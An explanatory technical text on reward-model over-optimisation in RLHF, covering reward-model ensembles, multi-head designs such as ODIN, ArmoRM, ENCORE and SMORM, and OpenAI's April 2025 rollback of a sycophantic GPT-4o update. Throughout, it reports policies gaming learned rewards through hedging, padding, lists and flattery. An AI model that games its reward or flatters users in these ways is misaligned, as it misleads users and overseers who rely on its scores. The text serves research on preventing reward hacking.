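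Within each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, answers chosen by the largest single models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% if they shared their pretraining and 90% if they did not. During reinforcement learning, the score from a larger reward model fell most often for policies trained on single models and least often for those trained on ensembles with varied pretraining. That larger model was trained on the same preference data, and a separate language model used as a judge detected more reward hacking than it did.

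Eisenstein and colleagues also found that arbitrary prompt offsets make the minimum less useful. If one model's scores for a prompt are all five points below the others', the minimum is always that model's score, and the ensemble effectively has one member. The researchers therefore added a reward-centring term to the training loss, like the one in Puri and Prakash's experiment. Even then, the minimum generally did worse than the average. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on Reddit summaries, which may help to explain why they looked better with Coste and colleagues' tiny proxies.

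### Three heads on one network

An ensemble of full models takes a lot of memory, and varied pretraining costs far more. Ahmed and colleagues kept one network and gave it three heads:

r(x, y) = min over i = 1, 2, 3 of (w_i · h(x, y) + b_i)

The three heads share the features h, but each starts from different random weights. They all train on the same preference pairs, and the lowest of their three scores becomes the reward.

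The experiment used OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, the collection of instructions that Coste and colleagues used, and the labels again had 25% noise. Ahmed and colleagues trained policies for 15 epochs of PPO against a single reward model, three separate models or the three-headed model, and averaged each result over three random seeds.

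With the single model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model largely prevented the fall, and its gold scores were similar to those of the three separate models. With only three seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the two ensembles.

Ahmed and colleagues call the savings "tremendous" but do not measure them, though a parameter count gives a rough idea. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the network has M parameters and each head has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on one network need M + kL. At two bytes per parameter, three separate reward models based on OPT-1.3B occupy about 7.8 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for one. OPT-1.3B computes 2,048 features, so adding two heads to a single model takes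 only about 4,100 more parameters, or 8 kilobytes. The proportional saving is smaller during PPO, because the policy, the starting model and the network that predicts scores also take up memory.

The three-headed model also needed less training. It took one epoch, while the three separate models took three each, or nine in total. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the separate models for only one epoch, the ensemble failed to prevent over-optimisation. They suggest that the shared design copes better with features that the data poorly determine. However, the difference in training time makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from sharing the network.

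There is also reason to expect heads on one network to end up alike, because with fixed features the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in a head's weights and has no separate local minima where different heads could settle. Heads trained long enough on the same pairs would approach the same scores for answers like those in the data. They would keep their initial differences only along directions in which the features of the paired answers never differ. Training for a single epoch preserves more of the initial variation, which may have helped the three-headed model. Gleave and Irving had found too little variety even when each ensemble member was a complete network, fine-tuned separately.

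Zhang and colleagues tried to restore some variety by giving each member its own LoRA matrices, called an adapter, as well as its own head. They used three members and a 7-billion-parameter base model. After PPO, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the policy trained with plain heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10. The gap is small relative to the reported uncertainties, so this is only weak evidence for the adapters. The researchers could not run PPO with three separate reward models because loading them took too much memory.

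The best number of heads remains unclear. Ahmed and colleagues say they chose three because earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member. But Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four, and little difference between four and five.

### What averaging removes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a theoretical case for ensembles. Their Theorem 3 concerns a policy that trains on the average of n reward models, and compares it with one that trains on the gold reward. The expected loss in gold reward is at most

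C × s × σ / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the gold reward among the starting model's answers, σ is the typical error of one reward model, and C is a factor that grows as β falls. Averaging four models halves the limit, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. The proof first shows that the mean squared error of the average of n models is σ²/n, because the products of different models' errors average to zero. It then applies the paper's earlier limit on the loss that a given error in the reward can cause.

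The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that their errors average to zero for every answer. Repeated runs on one dataset do not generally meet the second condition. Their average approaches whatever score that dataset and training method produce on average, which may differ from the gold reward. If the difference for some answer is b and the variance between runs is v, then

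mean squared error = b² + v/n

With b = 0.5 and v = 1, the error falls from 1.25 for one model to 0.58 for three and 0.26 for a hundred, but never below 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

Correlation between errors has a similar effect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the average error as

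σ² × (1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. As n grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. An ensemble is therefore worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent members. In tests on reward models from several families, four models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured quality with another learned model, and noise in that measure looks like an error common to the whole ensemble. Three heads on one network would probably have more strongly correlated errors than models from different families.

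The theorem does not cover taking the minimum of the heads' scores. If three heads have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, their lowest score is on average 0.85σ below the correct one. This shift has no effect on the policy if σ is the same for every answer to a prompt. When σ varies, the minimum penalises the answers on which the heads differ most, much as the variance penalty does, and this can also discourage good answers that are unfamiliar. With ten heads the average shift would be 1.54σ, so adding heads makes the penalty larger.

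Penalising uncertainty can be very effective when the errors are independent. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a choice among three answers whose scores had independent errors averaging zero. A policy that ignored the uncertainty did worse than a uniformly random one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took it into account.

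Results with real reward models are less pronounced. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Ranking answers by their minimum score across the models selected a correct answer for 13 problems, ranking by average score did so for 12, and the best single model did so for nine. The model that wrote the answers was correct only 3% of the time, so these small differences do not show which rule is better.

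### Errors that every head shares

A bias common to all the heads survives both the average and the minimum. Suppose q is an answer's true quality, b is the shared bias and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the heads' separate errors. Then

average = q + b + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3

minimum = q + b + min(e₁, e₂, e₃)

Combining the scores changes only the last term. In the earlier invented example, a correct answer scored 2.0 and a wrong answer gained half a point for each hedging word. If all three heads have learned that bonus, a wrong answer with five hedging words outscores a plain correct one, 2.5 to 2.0, under either rule. The variance penalty is zero because the heads agree.

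The minimum helps when the heads have learned bonuses of different sizes. Suppose three heads add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points per hedging word. The average still puts the wrong answer ahead at five hedging words, but the minimum does so only at seven, when the head with the smallest bonus adds 2.1 points. Subtracting half the variance from the average also leaves the wrong answer ahead at five words, but because the variance grows with the square of the number of words, further hedging stops raising the score at about 19. The minimum would block the exploit completely only if one of the heads had no hedging bonus.

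Heads trained on the same labels are unlikely to disagree about a bias in those labels. In the mixture that Viswanathan and colleagues built, a tenth or a fifth of the pairs consistently favoured hedged language, so every head trained on it would receive the same evidence that hedging is good. Ensembles are better suited to detecting errors where the data don't determine the reward, such as the offset between refusals and helpful replies when labellers never compare the two. Different random starting weights could then give the heads different offsets, and their disagreement would reveal the problem.

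Some errors are common to the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such patterns in the outputs of policies trained against ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in a list format, so the labels showed no preference for lists. Yet the share of lists rose to roughly half when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and also when it was trained against three of the five members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text, although labellers had only slightly preferred length and copying. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the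 same wrong direction.

Using different model families does not guarantee protection either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded solutions to school mathematics problems by the average log-probability that four language models gave to a "Yes" verdict. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so only three were separate from the model being trained.

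Comparing the heads' scores cannot detect an error that all the heads share equally. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every head's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Three heads that each give an answer 2.5 points could be right about a good answer or equally wrong about a bad one. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell these cases apart, such as new human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

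With mixed preference data, agreement between the heads can also hide disagreement between labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a refusal to a helpful reply and 40% prefer the reverse. Each head learns to score the refusal about 0.41 points higher, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to a 60% preference. With enough data, three heads might learn gaps of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. This narrow spread reflects only the randomness of training, and more labels would shrink it further, even though 40% of labellers would still prefer the helpful reply. The score distributions of Siththaranjan and colleagues aim to keep a wide spread in such cases. Taking the lowest score across heads doesn't protect the minority's standard, because heads trained on the same pooled labels all learn the same compromise.

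## One head for each attribute

A developer can train each head on labels for a single attribute, such as correctness, safety or length, rather than training every head on the same pooled labels. A wrong answer that scores well overall because it is charming is then easy to spot, because it gets a low score from the correctness head.

Policy training still needs a single number, so the developer has to decide what to do with the separate scores. Four designs from 2024 to 2026 handle this differently. ODIN discards the head for an unwanted attribute. ArmoRM changes the heads' weights from prompt to prompt. ENCORE gives less weight to heads whose ratings are widely spread. SMORM uses attribute heads mainly to improve the features that an ordinary preference head uses.

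### How a weighted sum can restore a tie

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is correct but curt, and answer B is friendly but wrong. A reward model with one score gives each of them 2.0, so the policy has no reason to prefer A. A model with two heads tells them apart, but combining the heads can undo this:

| | Correctness | Warmth | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
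|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Equal weights restore the tie. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put A ahead, but a wrong answer with a warmth score of about 5.7 would tie with A. Even if people rate warmth only from 0 to 4, a linear head has no upper limit, so a policy could reach 5.7 with answers unlike any the raters saw. Unless the weight on warmth is zero, some amount of warmth will make up for a wrong answer.

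The policy could learn the wrong thing even if both heads were right about both answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines this kind of failure as one where every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. The paper calls this "a property of the aggregate, not of any individual channel".

### Discarding a length head

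Some attributes should count for nothing. Labellers often prefer longer answers, and policies exploit this by padding. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L on the same features. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

ranking loss = −ln P(preferred answer wins), using r_Q + r_L as the score

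length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

The first loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two heads' scores. In the second, L is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch. This loss is lowest when the quality scores don't correlate with length and the length scores correlate perfectly with it. The third pushes the two heads' weights towards perpendicular directions. A quality head with weights of zero would satisfy the last two losses, so the researchers normalise the weights to prevent this.

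After training, the developer throws away the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone. This design needs no new ratings, because a program can count tokens. Chen and colleagues used 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant.

The quality head's correlation with length was only −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was less accurate than the ordinary model on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (82.4% against 86.8%) and more accurate where they preferred the shorter one (45.4% against 39.3%), though still below chance.

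Longer answers may often be better for other reasons, which would make pairs where the shorter answer won harder to rank correctly. But the length loss may also leave some of the bias in place, because it measures correlation across answers to many prompts, whereas a policy exploits differences between answers to one prompt. The network could lower the correlation by reducing every score on prompts that tend to get long answers, without changing how it ranks the answers to any one prompt.

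Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method, then had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. They looked for the best result at each average length, because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's policies did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the researchers had spent more effort tuning length penalties and reward limits for the ordinary model. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. Each comparison used only 60 prompts.

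The method suits an attribute that a developer can name and measure, and that the reward should always ignore. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of reward hacking to future work. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses the broader problem of separating the factors that should affect a reward from spurious ones. It lists length, formatting and sycophantic agreement as known examples of spurious factors.

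### Nineteen heads and a gate

A developer cannot discard correctness or safety, and how much each matters depends on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM to adjust the weights automatically:

1. Take a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and freeze its network.
2. Fit 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets, one head for each attribute in each rating scheme.
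3. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity head's score from the other heads' scores, so that they no longer correlate with verbosity.
4. Train a gate, a small network that reads the prompt's features and returns 19 weights, none of them negative and summing to one.

The heads minimise the squared difference between their scores and the ratings:

loss = sum over rated attributes of (w_k · h(x, y) − rating_k)²

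Most answers have ratings for only a few attributes, so the loss skips the missing ratings. Ratings contain information that preference pairs lose, since two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same preference label as two rated 2 and 3. Ratings also fix the offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt, because a head should give the same score to any two answers with the same rating, even if their prompts differ.

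The final score is

R(x, y) = sum over heads of g_k(x) × (r_k(x, y) − λ_k × r_verbosity(x, y))

where g_k is the gate's weight for head k and λ_k is the multiple from step 3. The gate trains on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss while everything else stays frozen. It reads only the prompt, so the policy cannot influence the weights.

For the rice question, the gate might give correctness a weight of 0.9. Answer A would then score 2.8, and a wrong answer would need a warmth score of 19 to match it. This weighting makes the exploit much harder to reach, but the score for any one prompt is still a weighted sum.

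The verbosity correction has a similar limit, because Wang and colleagues chose the λ values using answers from UltraFeedback, one of the rated datasets. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning, so a correction set in advance may stop working as the policy's answers change.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM scored higher than its starting model on difficult chat (76.8, up from 65.1) and reasoning (97.3, up from 86.4), but lower on ordinary chat (96.9, down from 99.4).

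It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from having separate heads, because Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary head on the same data. ArmoRM's heads and gate trained on about 585,000 rated answers and a million preference pairs. The gate's data included 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical solutions, which may have helped with reasoning. The researchers also did not train a policy. Nineteen heads do not rule out overlap between good and bad answers, as ArmoRM's scores for the Wimbledon question showed.

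### Whether the labels describe the heads

Wang and colleagues hope that labelled heads will let people see why an answer scored well. If 60% of a score came from length, a developer could notice and correct it. This works only if each head measures the attribute it is labelled with. MRMBench cannot check this because it tests the features beneath a head, not the head itself.

An informal audit of ArmoRM from 2026 tested the heads one at a time. A head passed if it scored the preferred answer higher in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically significant. By the auditor's count, the results depended heavily on the data:

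| Test data | Pairs | Heads that passed, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 |
| HelpSteer2, overall preference | 799 | 18 |

The auditor concluded that the heads work but that HH-RLHF cannot show it, because its answers differ in many ways at once.

The contrast between HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF is smaller than it looks. On HelpSteer2, the heads for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity were right in only 57.8% to 64.3% of pairs, yet the auditor counted all four as passes. On HH-RLHF, three heads that were right in 56.8% to 61.3% of pairs did not pass. With 800 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so all three were clearly better than chance. A 65% threshold is also high for HH-RLHF, since the models that Zeng and colleagues trained on each half of it reached only about 67%.

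The auditor used the first 800 pairs from a file that combines the Helpful and Harmless halves, enough to measure a head's accuracy to within about 3.5 points. But the auditor did not record how many pairs came from each half, so we can't tell what accuracy to expect. The helpfulness head was right only 42.9% of the time, which would be a clear failure on Helpful pairs but unsurprising on Harmless ones, where Zeng and colleagues' Helpful model scored 35.9%.

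The audit reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of the 19 heads that Wang and colleagues list has any of those names. Their list includes five heads for code and several for overall quality. The auditor must therefore have mislabelled some of the outputs, so the results for those heads don't show whether ArmoRM's own labels are accurate.

The most useful test used pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of 200 such pairs correctly, and the complexity head 85.7% of 35, so these two heads seem to measure the attributes they are named after. The heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence ranked only 64.5% to 67.1% of their pairs correctly. ArmoRM was trained on HelpSteer, which uses the same five attributes as HelpSteer2, so even the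 good results may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

### Correlation between heads

The audit also found that many heads give similar scores. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. The head labelled safety scored the right answer higher in 81% of 447 pairs of mathematics answers, where safety hardly matters. Either that label was wrong too, or the head partly measures general quality.

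Yet the heads' weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. This is possible because the covariance of two heads' scores also depends on the features:

Cov(r_i, r_j) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If one head uses only the first feature and another only the second, their weights are perpendicular. But if those two features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the heads' scores. For the same reason, ODIN's orthogonality loss could not by itself remove the correlation with length.

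Some correlation between heads is legitimate, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful, but it makes the weights misleading. If eight heads all measure general quality and one measures safety, equal weights give safety a ninth of the total. Two heads that agree on ordinary answers may also stop agreeing during training, when the policy finds answers that sound more helpful without being more correct.

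### Weighting heads by the spread of their ratings

ArmoRM needed a million preference pairs to learn its weights. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set such weights without further training. They chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate answers on each rule from 0 to 1, using about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They then fitted one head per rule to the ratings on an 8-billion-parameter network, again with a squared-error loss.

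The weights depend on entropy, which measures how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible scores. If p_s is the share of answers with score s, then

H = −(sum over scores of p_s × ln p_s)

weight of rule k = e^(−H_k/τ) / (sum over rules of e^(−H_j/τ))

The researchers set τ to 2. Suppose one rule's ratings are split equally between two scores and another's are split equally among ten. Their entropies are 0.69 and 2.30, so if these were the only two rules, their weights would be 0.69 and 0.31.

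Rules with lower entropy are favoured because they tended to predict human preferences more accurately. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. An extended version, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), reports −0.94 with a smaller rating model and −0.89 with 20 rules.

But entropy does not depend on which answers get the high ratings. If every safe answer were rated 1 on a rule and every harmful one 0, the entropy would be the same as if the ratings were reversed. A rule on which every answer got the same rating would have zero entropy and the largest weight, though its ratings could not be used to rank answers. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely, and suggest that they could reflect a confident judgement that every answer satisfies the rule. A rule that few answers break is more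 likely. It would get a large weight because violations are rare, whether or not the rating model detects them reliably.

The paper's theorem does not close this gap. It shows that Bradley–Terry training leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule does not rate preferred answers above rejected ones. Li and colleagues call such a rule "maximally entropic", but a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over ten scores can still rank every pair correctly.

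ENCORE was 88.5% accurate on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 86.0% for a trained gate and 82.7% for a single Bradley–Terry head with the same starting network. Most of its advantage over equal weights came from one subset, DoNotAnswer, where it got 17 more of the 136 pairs right, raising accuracy from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting network, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights also beat equal weights, averaging 80.6%. The choice of weights matters, but results from two networks on one benchmark are not much evidence that entropy is the right way to choose them. Li and colleagues did not train a policy, so ENCORE's effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

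### Training preferences and attributes together

SMORM gives the attribute heads a different job. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put a preference head and a set of attribute heads on one network and train all of it with two losses at once:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer wins) + squared error of the attribute scores

The first part uses preference pairs and the second uses rated answers. The two datasets can contain entirely different prompts and answers. Unlike ArmoRM, SMORM does not freeze the network, so the ratings can change the features the preference head relies on.

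A developer can then score an answer with the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of those two scores. The first option, SMORM-F, does not add up attribute scores, so the attribute heads affect the reward only through the features they helped to train.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly for over-optimisation. They trained reward models on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and the attribute heads on HelpSteer2 ratings. The reward models and the policy both started from Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. The policy's prompts came from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, so they were unlike the reward models' training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback supplied the gold reward. PPO ran with no KL penalty, and best-of-N used up to 405 answers, a KL divergence of about 5 nats.

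The experiments compared SMORM with an ordinary reward model and three remedies: ODIN; GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text so that it keeps more general features; and averaging the scores of a preference model and an attribute model trained separately.

| Reward model | Gold score during PPO | Gold score as N rose |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
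| Separate models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with the ordinary model |
| SMORM | Rose furthest | Rose furthest |

SMORM-F did about as well as the version that averaged both kinds of head. Part of SMORM's lead over ODIN, GRM and the ordinary model could come from its extra ratings, which those models did not use. The comparison with separate models is the most informative because they used the same ratings as SMORM, so its lead over them suggests that sharing a network also helps.

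Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier remedies fail on prompts unlike the reward model's training data, but their other experiments show that such prompts were neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. When they built the reward models from Mistral-7B instead, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better. When the training data and the prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, the gold score still rose and then fell during PPO with both the ordinary model and GRM.

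In that second setting, SMORM's gold score rose throughout. The best-of-N results with Gemma-2B were similar. As N grew, the ordinary model's gold score fell, GRM's rose slowly and levelled off, and SMORM's kept rising. These results don't show that SMORM prevents over-optimisation altogether, since its gold score might have peaked in a longer run or at a larger N.

GPT-4o, used as a separate judge on 500 prompts, also preferred the policy trained with SMORM-F to the one trained with the ordinary reward model. It chose the SMORM-F policy's answers 75.7% of the time when the reward models were trained on 40,000 preference pairs, and 71.3% with 400,000. Against the policy trained with GRM, the figures were 69.5% and 65.7%. GPT-4o was told to consider depth and level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers.

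### Which attributes the policy exploited

Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute heads to score the policies' answers on the unfamiliar prompts and find out how the ordinary reward model failed. Under the ordinary model, scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Longer and more elaborate answers had made up for worse content. Under SMORM-F, all five scores rose.

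The second result is partly circular, because the attribute heads share a network with the head used to train the policy and could share its errors. The gold score, which came from a different model, supports the same conclusion. The first result is less open to this objection, because the policy was never trained against SMORM. Attribute heads could therefore be useful as monitors even if they contribute nothing to the reward.

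### The link between the two losses

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for combining Bradley–Terry training with regression. The slope of the logistic function is never more than a quarter, so an error in a score gap changes the predicted preference probability by at most a quarter as much. From this they derive

average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. If the typical error is 0.4 points, the predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 0.14 on average. The 2 in the formula relies on the errors in a pair not tending to have opposite signs. Without that assumption it has to be a 4, and the limit in this example becomes 0.2.

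A model that predicts ratings well also predicts preferences well, but a perfect Bradley–Terry model can have a large squared error on ratings. For example, adding five points to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged but makes the scores poor predictions of ratings.

Their first theorem concerns the relation between the heads. If preferred answers tend to have higher ratings overall, then after training

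average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε that depend on the data and the features. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why SMORM-F does as well as averaging all the heads. A high preference score guarantees a minimum level of rated quality.

That guarantee may be weak. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a preference score of 4 guarantees an average of at least 1, and a score of 6 guarantees at least 2. The answer with the lower preference score could still have the higher average, say 3 against 2. HelpSteer2's attributes also include complexity and verbosity, so style can offset errors in the average. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it does not explain why training them jointly should help.

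According to a second theorem, training the two heads together should, with enough data, give both smaller errors than training them separately, because the ratings provide extra information about the network's parameters. The result assumes that one set of parameters is right for both tasks and that training finds it. With mixed preference data, the first assumption could fail if the people who rated the answers and the people who compared them applied conflicting standards.

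### A 7-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion one

Joint training improved the attribute heads most. With Mistral-7B, 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, the attribute heads' average score on RewardBench rose from 66.0 without the preference loss to 79.9 with it. The preference head scored 77.8, compared with 76.4 for the best GRM variant.

Part of the improvement came from less noise in the style heads. RM-Bench, another benchmark, includes pairs of answers that have the same style but differ in key information. When the attribute model was trained alone, the difference between the two answers' complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so irrelevant differences in complexity could easily decide which answer had the higher total. After joint training, the variances were 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

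Zhang and colleagues then added a gate like ArmoRM's and compared their 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one that had also trained on HelpSteer2. The smaller model averaged 89.0 on RewardBench and the larger one 88.8:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMORM, 7B | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3, 70B | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

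SMORM's lead of 0.2 points is too small to establish that either model is better. The 70-billion-parameter model did better on safety and reasoning, and SMORM's lead came almost entirely from ordinary chat. SMORM also used 40,000 preference pairs in addition to the ratings. Matching a model ten times its size is still impressive, because preference pairs are much cheaper than a network that large. An 8-billion-parameter version of SMORM with 80,000 pairs averaged 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, which used about 16 times as much data.

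### The cost of attribute ratings

ODIN's length labels can be computed automatically, but the other three designs need each answer rated on several attributes. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 answers with five human ratings each. Zhang and colleagues describe several layers of human oversight and strict quality checks behind these ratings, and that process would be hard to pay for on a much larger scale. Language models can rate far more answers. Li and colleagues needed about 1.4 million ratings to cover 70,000 pairs of answers under ten rules. But a head trained on a language model's ratings can inherit that model's biases, and the policy can then exploit them.

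Zhang and colleagues argue that careful human ratings are more useful than a larger number of ratings from GPT models. With Gemma-2B, an attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8 on RewardBench, compared with 50.6 for one trained on UltraFeedback's 240,000 answers. With Mistral-7B, however, the UltraFeedback model scored higher, at 76.3 compared with 66.0 for HelpSteer2. Which dataset works better therefore seems to depend on the model being trained.

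A developer who already has ratings can use them to improve the attribute heads further without collecting more labels. Zhang and colleagues combined each answer's ratings into a total, used the totals to make preference pairs, and trained both kinds of head on the same data. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on UltraFeedback. Guessing would score 50, so these small models had learned little from the ratings either way.

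## Combining several rewards while training the policy

Even when each quality has its own reward, the policy can increase the combined reward by improving whichever is easiest to improve while another falls. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after a change to its mix of rewards apparently made ChatGPT sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

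According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on reward signals from several sources, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the primary reward, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

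This can happen without any change to the primary reward. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one two points higher. The frank answer leads by 0.2 points if the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if the weight is 0.6. With β at 0.1, a 0.2-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about 7, so a modest change in one weight reverses which answer the policy learns to favour. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or include a training run without the thumbs reward, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

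Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release and released the model anyway. The user trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward, and flattery could improve both the trial results and the reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

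### Stopping each reward at a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied over-optimisation of combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), 18 months before the GPT-4o update. They proposed raising each reward only to its "proxy point", the level at which it stops being a useful guide to quality.

The task was to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. The policy, GPT-2, received two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording of its line matches the line a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

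To measure true quality, the researchers averaged three measures of word overlap with the human line and three measures of the variety and length of the policy's text. The researchers chose these measures because they produced over-optimisation, not because they represented human preferences. The word-overlap measures also resemble METEOR, so this is a fairly artificial test.

To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time with no KL penalty. For each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They then pooled the measurements from these runs and fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface's highest point did not match the proxy points found for each reward separately. The rewards were correlated, so training on one also changed the other, and the best level for each depended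 on the level of the other.

The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The best-performing method, called ξ-PPO, solves this problem:

minimise: KL(policy ‖ starting model)

subject to: average score on reward i = θ_i, for every reward i

Here θ_i is the threshold for reward i. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the starting model. To enforce the constraints, the method gives each reward a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts. The multiplier rises while the reward's average score is below the threshold and falls while it is above. In ξ-PPO the multiplier can range from −1 to 1, so a reward that has overshot its threshold can get a negative weight, which pushes its score back down.

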